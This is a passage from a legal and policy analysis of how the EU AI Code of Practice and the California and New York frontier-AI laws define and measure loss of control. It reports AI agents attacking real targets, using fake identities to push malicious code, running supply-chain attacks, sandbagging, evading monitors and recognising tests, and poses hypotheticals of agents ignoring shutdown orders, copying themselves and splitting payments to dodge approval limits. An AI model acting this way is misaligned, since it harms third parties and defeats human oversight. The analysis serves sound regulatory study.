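The second model in the test offers the most promising route to a report. MLex (2026) refers to "unreleased models" in the plural, but Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two as unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the EU market, the exemption no longer covered it. OpenAI could not easily argue that turning off the safety filters made the model a different product, since the Code's glossary counts versions with few or no safeguards as the same model. A report on GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement would have to explain the whole chain of events, including the unreleased model's part.

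Coverage therefore depends on which models a company happens to test. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, the same attack might have fallen outside the Act. According to Hardwareluxx's summary of a Euronews report, a Commission official argued more broadly that the Act can apply if a model's escape affects the EU market. That reading fits the Act's purpose, but the text makes Article 55 depend on a model being placed on the EU market, not on its effects there.

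In October 2026, the EU was investigating both companies, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach at the time. OpenAI also filed an incident report about the German website its agents had hijacked. According to The Next Web, nobody has explained which obligation that report was meant to satisfy, given that no measurable harm had come to light.

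### Signatories and other providers

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

Article 55 lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page shows. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. Meta therefore doesn't have to adopt the Code's definition of loss of control or its five-day deadline. Article 55 still binds Meta, which would struggle to explain an assessment that ignored the control problems in Recital 110.

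### Is the definition too open to bind anyone?

Before the Code existed, the industry group CCIA complained that the Act was vague. Its *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) summarised a study it had commissioned, which found that the Act left systemic risks "largely undefined". CCIA asked for codes that specified which risks providers must assess. The Code specified these risks, but it didn't set out how much risk is acceptable. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no key performance indicators, and its chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version.

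A fair criticism of the Code is that each signatory sets its own risk tiers and safety margin and decides what is acceptable. Two providers could test identical models, find the same 3% uncertainty about escape and reach opposite decisions, and both could defend themselves under the Code if their reasoning was careful enough.

The drafters' best reply is that fixed figures soon become obsolete, though they made this argument about computing power. In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations may have been appropriate when the Act passed. They had drafted the chapter for about five to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. The Code's recital on interpretation also favours reading the text according to its purpose, so that it stays "future-proof" as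 AI develops.

This argument is strong against fixed technical thresholds but weak against fixed levels of harm. A training run that was exceptional in 2024 may soon be routine, but 50 deaths will be just as serious in 2030. The drafters could have set a maximum acceptable probability for a disaster on that scale without tying it to any technology. A provider would still have had to estimate that probability, with the same difficulties that SB 53's thresholds create at the planning stage, but it could not have chosen the limit itself.

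The Code's procedural requirements are much firmer. If a signatory writes no scenarios for loss of control, or sets no tier beyond what its model can already do, the AI Office can prove the failure from the signatory's own documents. The Office would find it much harder to show that a signatory with complete paperwork had accepted too much risk. That case would depend largely on whether the tests behind the tiers measured what they were supposed to.

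## Whether loss of control can be measured

A law against loss of control might require someone to measure whether a model could escape control (its capability), whether it tends to (its propensity), or whether people lost control of it on a particular day (an event). The answers can differ. A locksmith's ability to break into his neighbour's house, for example, is little evidence that he would do so or that he has.

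SB 53 refers to capability, propensity and events but does not set a measure for any of them. Section 22757.12(a)(2), in the text that AGORA reproduces, has large frontier developers set their own thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Paragraph (10), on models "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, brings in propensity, because a model that is able to circumvent oversight poses little danger if it never would. The reporting duty concerns events. New York's amended act also leaves the thresholds to the developer, so in both states each company's framework determines how the risk is measured.

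### The tiers in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public safety summary under the EU Code. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" with two elements from SB 53, which are evading "the controls of a model developer or user" and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

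The plural "controls" may matter, because it suggests filters, sandboxes and monitors, while SB 53's "control" can mean the developer's authority. A model that leaves through a connection someone forgot to close has arguably evaded the developer's authority without evading any filter, sandbox or monitor. The framework also refers to more than 50 "fatalities", though only as an example of severe harm, while the statute counts serious injuries too.

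OpenAI then sorts models into three tiers:

| Tier | Autonomy | Evading oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below the level of expert humans | Deceives only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios" |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods" |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control" |

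These are all capabilities. The tiers don't specify how often a model has to misbehave or how quickly people must be able to stop it. OpenAI calls them "exploratory", except for risks from AI self-improvement. Tier 3 is especially hard to verify because a model reaches it when monitoring no longer shows what the model is doing. The evidence would have to come from tests in which the testers already knew what the model had done and could see that the monitor missed it.

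OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgement the tiers require. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it deliberately underperformed without being detected, and it could "sometimes" evade internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Tier 2 requires a model to evade detection "reliably". An official who thought Astra had reached that tier would struggle to prove a company wrong for disagreeing, because the framework makes the decision "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI writes, however, that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

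Outsiders have already disputed OpenAI's judgement about hacking. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that, according to AI safety experts, the models behind the Hugging Face breach may have reached a risk category that required action under the company's own policies. OpenAI's card for Astra, published six weeks later, describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. That level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still uses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the policy's sections on safeguards for generally not stating how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

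### Evidence of capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published tests of whether AI agents can break out of a sandbox and whether they can copy themselves. Its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, is also relevant because a model would need similar skills to spread from one company's machines to another's. It simulates a company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

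A set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre also cautioned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Evidence of capability is still the strongest kind available, but only when it shows that a model can do a task under the conditions tested. A model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts, so AISI describes its results as minimum capabilities. Tests also become less useful over time. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking skill, OpenAI built its own version from more recent flaws, partly because the model might have seen the older ones in training. Any outsider with access to the model can repeat the tests, so developers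 don't hold all of this evidence.

### Evidence of propensity

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on a hacking challenge, 122 times in total. It gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, across ten runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

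Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. With so few runs, a true rate for Mythos 5 anywhere between about 11% and 35% would fit the result. That range is too narrow because it assumes that the runs were independent, but some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind for them.

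The instructions were also loose. AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but OpenAI points out that it didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI adds that some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge without doing so.

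AISI's September test was entirely simulated. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Some of its attacks may therefore reflect misread permission more than evasion of control. But Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit it to a list of local targets, which is much harder to excuse.

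Two other sets of results complicate the picture. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports how often models tried to cheat in AISI's earlier hacking tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks, in which reviewers flagged serious misbehaviour.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Another model |
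|---|---|---|---|
| AISI hacking tests, published July 2026 | An attempted out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% of runs | Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8% |
| AISI runs with live internet, July 2026 | An unsanctioned action against real targets | 1 of 35 runs | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 |
| AISI simulation, September 2026 | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| OpenAI simulated coding tasks, September 2026 | A higher-severity flag | 73 flags in 54,218 tasks | GPT-6 Astra: 34 flags |

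Astra's rate of evasion was more than four times Sol's in the simulated attacks but about half of Sol's in the coding tasks. Both results can be right, because the coding tasks resemble ordinary work, while the simulated attacks gave the models a difficult goal, attack skills and no filters. Sol's rate ranges from about one in eight to about one in 740, depending on the test. A model's propensity to evade therefore depends on the setting, and if a law required a company to report the rate without specifying the setting, the company could choose the one that produced the lowest rate.

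### From a rate to 50 deaths

Under SB 53, a risk of harm on this scale has to be "foreseeable and material". The rates are most useful for showing foreseeability. After September, OpenAI could hardly claim that an attack by Astra on outside targets was unforeseeable, although AISI only called such behaviour "possible" outside a simulation. It is also harder to foresee that an attack will kill 50 people than to foresee the attack itself.

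The rates are much less useful for judging materiality. Suppose customers gave Astra 1,000 comparable tasks a year on real networks, without safeguards, and it completed attacks at the same 29.2% rate, or 292 a year. If one such attack in 100,000 caused more than 50 casualties, the chance of a disaster in any year would be about 0.3%. If one in 1,000 did, the chance would be about 25%. Nobody has measured what proportion of attacks would cause that many casualties, and the estimate depends almost entirely on it.

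Safeguards matter just as much. If filters and monitoring stopped 99% of the attacks, the 25% would fall back to about 0.3%. All the most serious attempts in the July runs failed, which provides a little evidence about real defences. But AISI writes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

Even a low rate may not be reassuring. At the rate in OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra would produce more than 600 serious flags in a million tasks. Most would presumably be far from catastrophic, but one flagged case involved switching off the requirement for a person to approve each action and then scheduling an automation.

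### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, much as diesel cars ran cleaner when software that Volkswagen fitted detected an emissions test. AISI considered evaluation awareness the main limitation of its September results.

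Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model might attack more freely if it believes that nobody can get hurt. Anthropic found that in the four incidents it investigated, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. AISI says in its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it is "uncertain" when, or how far, its own agent understood that it was dealing with real people. An official therefore can't simply adjust a test result upwards to allow for good behaviour under observation.

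OpenAI tries to measure part of the problem by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions how someone will grade or monitor the model. The count misses anything the model doesn't write down, and OpenAI reports in its card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

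Regulators can measure a car's exhaust on ordinary roads to catch cheating on laboratory tests. The equivalent for an AI agent is a test on the live internet, and AISI's July runs showed who bears the risk of such a test. AISI has since been building tighter network controls for its hacking tests, which make the tests safer but may also make them easier for an agent to recognise.

### The developer's own logs

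Evidence that people have lost control of a model is usually in the developer's records. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents again suggests that the method works, but the company searched its own records with its own model. The first scan also looked for internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that evaded control inside a closed network.

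Transcripts can also be false. The Hugging Face investigators found that agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years the unredacted versions of documents they publish, but its incident-reporting rules do not require them to keep agents' logs. Developers send the state summaries of internal-use risk only every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reports, and the state could hardly check a company's account without them.

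Records that the agent can't edit are more dependable. AISI's alarm came from its security team's monitoring of network traffic, not from the agent's account of its work. GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, could independently confirm that the agents had broken its terms of service. An official with records from both ends of an attack can check one against the other.

### Measures an official could check

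AISI's July incident shows how an official could measure a loss of control. The misbehaviour began on 25 July. An alert on the morning of 28 July led staff to the problem, and within an hour they had stopped all of AISI's agents and isolated the machines. Detection therefore took about three days, and regaining control took at most an hour.

Time to detection should be measured from the first unauthorised act, though companies may prefer a later starting point. OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. If time is counted from detection, an alert could meet that target even if the software first detected the intrusion on its third day. Time to detection also leaves out incidents that nobody detects, so a company with poor monitoring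 could report a short average.

Time to regain control runs from the order to stop until the order takes effect. Inspectors could test this in an unannounced drill, without waiting for an accident. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current safeguards. They include a mechanism that stops a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Stopping the output doesn't undo what the model has already done elsewhere. After AISI had ended every run, it still had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. A 35-second stop also means little if the company took three days to notice the problem.

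The share of agents stopped would matter most in a case like the Hugging Face breach, which involved about 1,200 agents. Stopping 99.9% of them would leave one running, and one may be enough to restart the others or finish the attack. Calculating the percentage also requires knowing how many agents there were, which might be known only to the developer.

An official could also record whether the developer or the victim noticed first. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI connected it with its own test. This is strong evidence that OpenAI wasn't in control of its agents at the time, whatever its response times were supposed to be. The measure is hard to manipulate because the victim has its own records. But it doesn't measure how much danger there was, and it doesn't work when the victim never notices.

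### Evidence without a number

Courts decide many questions about risk without measuring it. In negligence cases, they ask whether someone took reasonable care against a foreseeable danger, which rarely requires a probability. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case that lawyers still cite on negligence, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the owners responsible even though most of the industry didn't carry radios either. It didn't calculate the chance of a storm, because it had evidence that warnings were available, a radio cost little and a careful captain who heard the warnings would have sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater.

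A court could treat loss of control in the same way, by asking what the developer knew about its model's behaviour, what precautions it could have taken and how much they would have cost. AISI's 29.2% would then be useful even though nobody can convert it into a probability of 50 deaths, because a developer that read the result and then gave the model unmonitored internet access would find that decision hard to justify. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend weak tiers merely by showing that its competitors' were just as weak.

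SB 53 already contains some of this language. In its findings, the legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". The act also excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". But the findings impose no duty of care, and the operative sections require only a framework that the developer writes itself.

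The main objection to a standard without numbers is that a developer can't know in advance whether it has complied. This is a real drawback, though hospitals and airlines have long operated under the same uncertainty. A more serious difficulty is that California's emergency office has to judge near misses, often from a short statement by the company whose care is in question. Negligence cases, by contrast, usually follow an injury, when a claimant has both a reason to demand the defendant's records and a legal right to see them.

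## How the definitions handle harm from many interacting agents

Nearly all of the tests described above measure one model from one developer. A model can do well on all of them and still contribute to a disaster, because agents that behave acceptably alone can do great damage together. The state definitions refer to "a frontier model", "a single incident" and "its frontier developer or user". When many interacting agents cause harm, a court has to decide whether these singular terms cover it.

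### How safe agents can produce an unsafe whole

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, sorts these failures by the agents' goals. Agents that share a goal can fail to coordinate. Agents with different goals can come into conflict, for example by using up a resource they all need. Agents that are supposed to compete can collude, as when two shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high.

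In one experiment in the report, researchers trained one language model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, then had both make way for an emergency vehicle. The two models failed to coordinate 77.5% of the time, compared with 5% for models without the extra training. Each had learned a rule that works when everyone follows it, so an inspector who tested either model only with others trained on the same conventions would have found nothing wrong. This was a small simulation, and the percentages are weak evidence about real traffic, but the same failure could happen wherever agents follow incompatible rules.

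Much simpler software has already caused a failure of this kind. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. According to the joint report of the two federal market regulators, a fund had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, and the program sold faster whenever trading volume rose. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster still. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. All the programs had operated as instructed. A five-second pause in futures trading stopped the cycle.

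If frontier models had caused the same crash, most of the loss would not count under the state laws, because both exclude falls in the value of equity.

Similar agents can be as dangerous together as mismatched ones. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. A company that uses one such agent to check another may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

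SB 53 does not require developers to look for harm from many interacting agents. A large developer can assess its model's capabilities by testing one agent at a time.

### Four cases

In each of these hypothetical cases, the total harm exceeds one of the state thresholds.

1. **Copies of one model.** A developer runs 2,000 copies of its frontier model as agents that maintain rented servers. At one in the morning, engineers order all of them to stop. Six hundred agents agree among themselves to finish the job first, copy themselves to customers' machines and delete stored files to make room. By breakfast, 40 customers have lost data worth $1.3 billion.
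2. **Five developers, one outage.** Agents from five developers manage electricity use for a smelter, a data centre, a chain of cold stores, a battery operator and a car-charging network. When the grid runs short, all five cut their use at once, see the price fall and switch back on together 90 seconds later. The swing trips the grid's safety equipment, and the power stays off for 14 hours. Sixty people die or suffer serious injuries. The charging network's staff had told their agent to stay off, but it switched back on anyway. Its model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. The other four models took more than 10^26, and their agents followed their instructions.
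3. **Ten thousand small losses.** Ten thousand companies use the same frontier model to pay their bills, and each tells its agent to ask a manager before paying more than $5,000. Over five months, every agent receives one false invoice for $150,000 and gets round the limit by splitting it into 31 payments. The agents never communicate. The losses add up to $1.5 billion.
4. **Obedient agents.** Three thousand hospitals and pharmacies use agents to order insulin, all built on frontier models. After a factory fire, each tells its agent to keep 30 days' supply in stock. Orders triple within an hour and wholesalers run out. Any hospital can switch off its own agent, but then it loses its place in the queue and the shortage continues. Over three weeks, 80 patients come to serious harm.

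The July attack on Hugging Face was a real example of the first case, but without the billion-dollar damage. The table assumes that the danger was foreseeable and that the models materially contributed to the harm, which would often be hard to prove.

| Case | Does a frontier model evade control? | Is it a single incident? | Within the state definitions? | Loss of control under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
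| 1. Copies of one model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Five developers, one outage | No, because the model that does is too small | Yes | No | Yes, for the charging agent's model |
| 3. Ten thousand small losses | Yes, in 10,000 companies | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| 4. Obedient agents | No | Doubtful | No | Probably not |

The state laws don't settle whether "a frontier model" means the file or one run of it, but the first case is easy under either reading. If the term means the file, the 600 agents are all one model that evaded control, and if it means a run, each agent is a frontier model that did.

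In the second case, whether the definition applies depends on the size of the model that disobeyed. If the smelter's agent had switched back on against orders and the charging agent had obeyed, the outage would have been identical, but the definition would probably have applied. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. But the charging agent's developer may never have trained a frontier model, and then it wouldn't be a frontier developer and even this encouragement wouldn't apply to it.

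The other four developers might also rely on the exclusion for harm that a model causes "in combination with other software", since a rival's agent is software in the ordinary sense. But the exclusion applies only if their own models did not materially contribute to the harm. A simpler defence is that their agents followed their instructions.

### Does "a frontier model" include several?

Both states have a general rule that singular words include the plural, which weighs against reading "a frontier model" as excluding groups. SB 53 is part of California's Business and Professions Code, and section 16 of that code provides that "The singular number includes the plural, and the plural the singular." Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16* (2026) shows that the rule dates from 1937. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Number, singular and plural* (2014), is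 almost the same.

California's rule applies "Unless the context otherwise requires", under section 8 of the code (Justia, *2009 California Business and Professions Code*, 2009). The context mostly favours the plural. The drafters wrote "a single incident" but only "a frontier model", which suggests they meant to limit the number of incidents but not the number of models. They also required a developer to report an incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so they expected some incidents to involve several. Because section 16 exists so that drafters don't have to write "one or more" every time, a company would have a weaker argument that this phrase shows they knew how to write a plural when they wanted one.

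A plural can refer to its members separately or together, though. "Ten men lifted a piano" could mean that each lifted one or that they lifted one together. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this difference in *Niz-Chavez v. Garland*, a 2021 immigration case. Federal law required the government to serve "a notice" containing certain details. The government had spread the details over two documents and argued that a federal rule much like California's allowed this. The Court disagreed, holding that the rule lets "a notice" apply to more than one notice but doesn't let several documents count together as one.

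By the same reasoning, the state definitions would cover ten models that each evade control but might not cover a group that evades control when no single member does. For example, 40 agents from several companies might share a pool of tasks, and whenever one agent stops, the others pick up its unfinished work. Each operator can stop her own agent at once, but the job continues until all 40 operators act together. The group is out of control in a practical sense, although no agent has disobeyed anyone.

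*Niz-Chavez* does not bind a California court interpreting a California statute, and SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally would support a broader reading. But the evasion clause refers to the control of "its" frontier developer or user, and a group of agents from several companies has no single developer. A court could say that the group evaded all of its developers and users together, though a rule about grammar would be weak support for such a broad reading.

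The wording also helps regulators because it doesn't require the model that contributes to the harm to be the one that evades control. The definition uses "a frontier model" separately for each. If the smelter's agent had disobeyed in the second case, the definition might therefore have covered the risk from the data centre's agent too, as long as that agent's model also contributed materially to the outage. The drafters may not have intended this, and a court might well assume that they had one model in mind. Still, it is a natural reading, and it would give every developer whose models interact with other companies' models a reason to consider what those models might do.

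New York's law defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", according to the New York State Senate's text. This is useful against companies that build a model together. It doesn't help with the outage, because the five developers had no agreement with one another or with the agents, which aren't persons.

### Counting incidents in California

The rule about singulars doesn't apply where the context requires otherwise, and the word "single" does require otherwise, so "a single incident" can't mean several. The ten thousand false invoices therefore fall within the definition only if they are all one incident, and neither state defines "incident".

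Insurance law offers the closest guidance. Property policies often cap what an insurer pays for one "occurrence" and make the customer bear the first part of each loss (the deductible). Either side can gain or lose millions of dollars depending on the number of occurrences, so insurers and customers have asked courts to count them for decades.

California courts count occurrences by the cause of the losses. In *Eott Energy Corp. v. Storebrand International Insurance* (Croskey, 1996), tanker drivers had stolen $1.5 million worth of diesel in 653 thefts over 11 months by disconnecting the fuel meters while they filled their trucks. The policy had a $100,000 deductible for each occurrence, and no single theft reached it, so the insurer owed nothing if the thefts were counted separately. The trial court counted them separately, but the appeal court reversed, holding that the thefts would be one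 occurrence if they were part of an organised scheme. It relied partly on earlier decisions that treated 40 forged cheques as one loss and an employee's scratching of many window panes as one occurrence.

In *Apex Solutions, Inc. v. Falls Lake Insurance Management Company, Inc* (2024), the California Court of Appeal applied the same approach to a case where counting the losses separately would have helped the customer. Burglars had emptied two vaults at an Oakland cannabis business, nearly an hour apart. The business argued that two different groups had broken in and wanted two payments of up to $600,000, but it got only one. Horvitz & Levy's *Insurance* (2024) summarises the decision as saying that "occurrence" in a property policy refers to the cause of the loss.

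If one gang sent all ten thousand invoices, they closely resemble the diesel thefts and would probably count as one occurrence under the cause test. If unrelated fraudsters sent them, someone would have to argue that the common cause was the model's tendency to split payments. That argument has some support, since Croskey wrote of claims "all due to the same cause or a related cause". But it is odd for the answer to depend on whether the fraudsters knew each other, because the model behaved the same way in both cases and the state has the same reason to want to know about it.

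There are reasons to doubt that a court would apply the cause test to SB 53. The test developed around the word "occurrence", while SB 53 uses "incident". In both insurance cases, the side that wanted a higher count argued that "occurrence" means an event or incident in ordinary English. The courts rejected the argument because of how insurance policies use the word, and they did not need to decide whether 653 thefts could be one "incident". A judge reading SB 53 has no established technical meaning of "incident" to rely on and might start with the dictionary.

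The insurance cause test also serves a different purpose from SB 53's single-incident requirement. In a California landslide dispute described by the law firm Troutman, the courts separated the question of whether a policy provided coverage from how much it provided, and used the cause of the damage to settle the amount. SB 53's requirement determines whether a danger counts as a catastrophic risk at all.

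The bill's history is the biggest obstacle to combining ten thousand frauds into one occurrence. The legislature deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" from an early draft, and the diesel thefts counted as one occurrence only if they belonged to a scheme. A lawyer who relies on the diesel case is therefore asking the court to restore a word the legislature deleted. The liberal construction clause would help her, but probably not enough.

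### Counting in New York, and the World Trade Center

New York's courts use an "unfortunate event" test, which tends to produce higher counts. They ask whether the events were close together in time and place, and whether they belonged to one unbroken chain of causes. In a 1959 case, *Arthur A. Johnson Corp. v. Indemnity Insurance Co.*, heavy rain brought down the walls of two neighbouring buildings about 50 minutes apart. The state's highest court counted two accidents, although the same rain had caused both. California's court counted one occurrence when burglars emptied two vaults a similar time apart.

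The difference is even greater when the victims are scattered. General Electric argued that the many asbestos claims against it came from one occurrence, its failure to warn of the danger. New York's highest court rejected this in 2007, holding that each person's exposure was a separate occurrence because the claimants were exposed at different times and places. The ten thousand companies in the third case closely resemble those claimants, because they suffered similar losses from one manufacturer's product, but on different days, in different offices and after different people had sent the invoices.

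California and New York use identical words in their AI laws, but their courts could count incidents differently. A New York court that borrowed from the state's insurance cases would almost certainly count ten thousand incidents where a California court might count one, so a developer that operates in both states has to plan for both outcomes.

In the insurance litigation over the World Trade Center, the amount owed depended partly on whether and how a policy defined "occurrence". Larry Silverstein's companies leased the complex in July 2001 and insured it for about $3.5 billion per occurrence. Two hijacked planes struck the towers 17 minutes apart on 11 September. If the attack was two occurrences, the insurers might owe about $7 billion. Some insurers had agreed to a policy form that treated losses from "one series of similar causes" as one occurrence, and a federal appeals court held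 in 2003 that the attack was clearly one occurrence under this wording. Other insurers had used a form that didn't define the term. For them the court left the question to a jury, which decided in December 2004 that there had been two occurrences.

The same attack was therefore one occurrence under some policies and two under others, and resolving the question took more than three years. The state laws don't define "incident", which could cause the same uncertainty, and a developer has only days to decide whether it must report.

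The single-incident requirement does have a sensible purpose, which is to keep unrelated errors from being added together. Without it, any widely used product would eventually reach the damage threshold through ordinary mistakes. If 11 million customers each lost $100 to an agent's booking errors over several years, the total would be $1.1 billion, but nobody would call that a catastrophe.

AI makes repeated small losses unusually easy to cause. A human fraudster has to spend time on every victim, so taking $150,000 from each of ten thousand companies would require a large organisation, which would leave evidence of a scheme. Copies of a model can make the same mistake everywhere without any organisation, because they have the same weights. A rule that combines losses only when somebody planned them together will tend to miss this kind of harm.

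### What the EU Code adds

The Code largely avoids the counting problem because it sets no numerical threshold for total losses. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, a provider may include "multiple similar serious incidents" that happen within the reporting period in the report on the first. Each incident must still be serious on its own. A $150,000 loss could ruin a bakery but barely affect a car maker, so the provider in the third case might have to report only some of the ten thousand losses. But the full report must also include any connected patterns that the provider's monitoring has detected, and ten thousand split invoices would form a conspicuous one.

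The Code also gives groups of agents more attention before anything goes wrong. It requires testers to use the model as they expect customers to use it, including with the same access to tools. If they expect customers to run it in groups, testing only one agent would be hard to defend. The Code's examples of safeguards include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify which model an agent runs on, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. Signatories can choose other safeguards.

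In the second case, all five providers might have to report the outage, because people died and providers must report a death even if a model's involvement led to it only "indirectly". If the companies noticed their own part in the outage, the AI Office could compare five accounts of the same 90 seconds, which would be far more useful than anything the state laws would produce. But the smelter's agent did nothing unusual that evening, so its developer might not think to investigate. The Code does require signatories to review media and police reports for signs of serious incidents, which should at least lead the developer to consider whether its agent was involved.

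The insulin shortage is the hardest case in Europe too. The Code defines loss of control by whether people can direct, modify or shut down "a model", and every hospital could do all three. No one could end the shortage, but that is different from being unable to control a model. A provider may still have to assess the danger as a risk to public health, since the Code lists a model's interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. If a patient comes to serious harm, the provider may also have to report the harm. The Code therefore probably covers the case without treating it as loss of control.

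The European Commission's guidance on AI agents describes two sets of rules, one for the agent as an AI system and another for the general-purpose model it runs on. Both apply to identifiable products with identifiable providers. As a group, the three thousand agents have no provider, and nobody has a duty to assess them together.

### Will a serious case always involve a covered model?

A defender of the state laws could reply that these gaps are mostly theoretical. The definition requires only that one frontier model do one of the listed things and contribute to the harm. On this view, any disaster on this scale is likely to involve at least one of the most capable models. If 999 small agents and one frontier model bring down a hospital network together, the frontier model's developer has to consider that risk, and the state has a company to question.

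Only the newest models passed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which is some evidence that dangerous skills are concentrated in a few models. If they are, a law aimed at those models will cover most deliberate attacks. SB 53's findings also give a reason not to go further, to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York's act leaves duties under other laws intact, so electricity regulators and health departments would investigate a blackout or an insulin shortage whether or not an AI law applied.

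This argument is strongest for the first case and for attacks in general. It is weaker for the outage, because switching on a charging network at the wrong moment takes no exceptional skill, and companies that run thousands of agents have good reason to choose small models, which cost less to run. The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow as computing gets cheaper, but small models will also improve.

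The argument doesn't address the problem in the other two cases. The ten thousand companies that lost money were all using a covered model from a large developer, and the model evaded its users' control at every company. The definition probably doesn't apply there, because of how a court would count the losses. In the insulin case, the definition wouldn't apply even if every agent ran on the largest model in the world, because each agent did what its hospital had asked.

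## Proving which agents contributed to a harm

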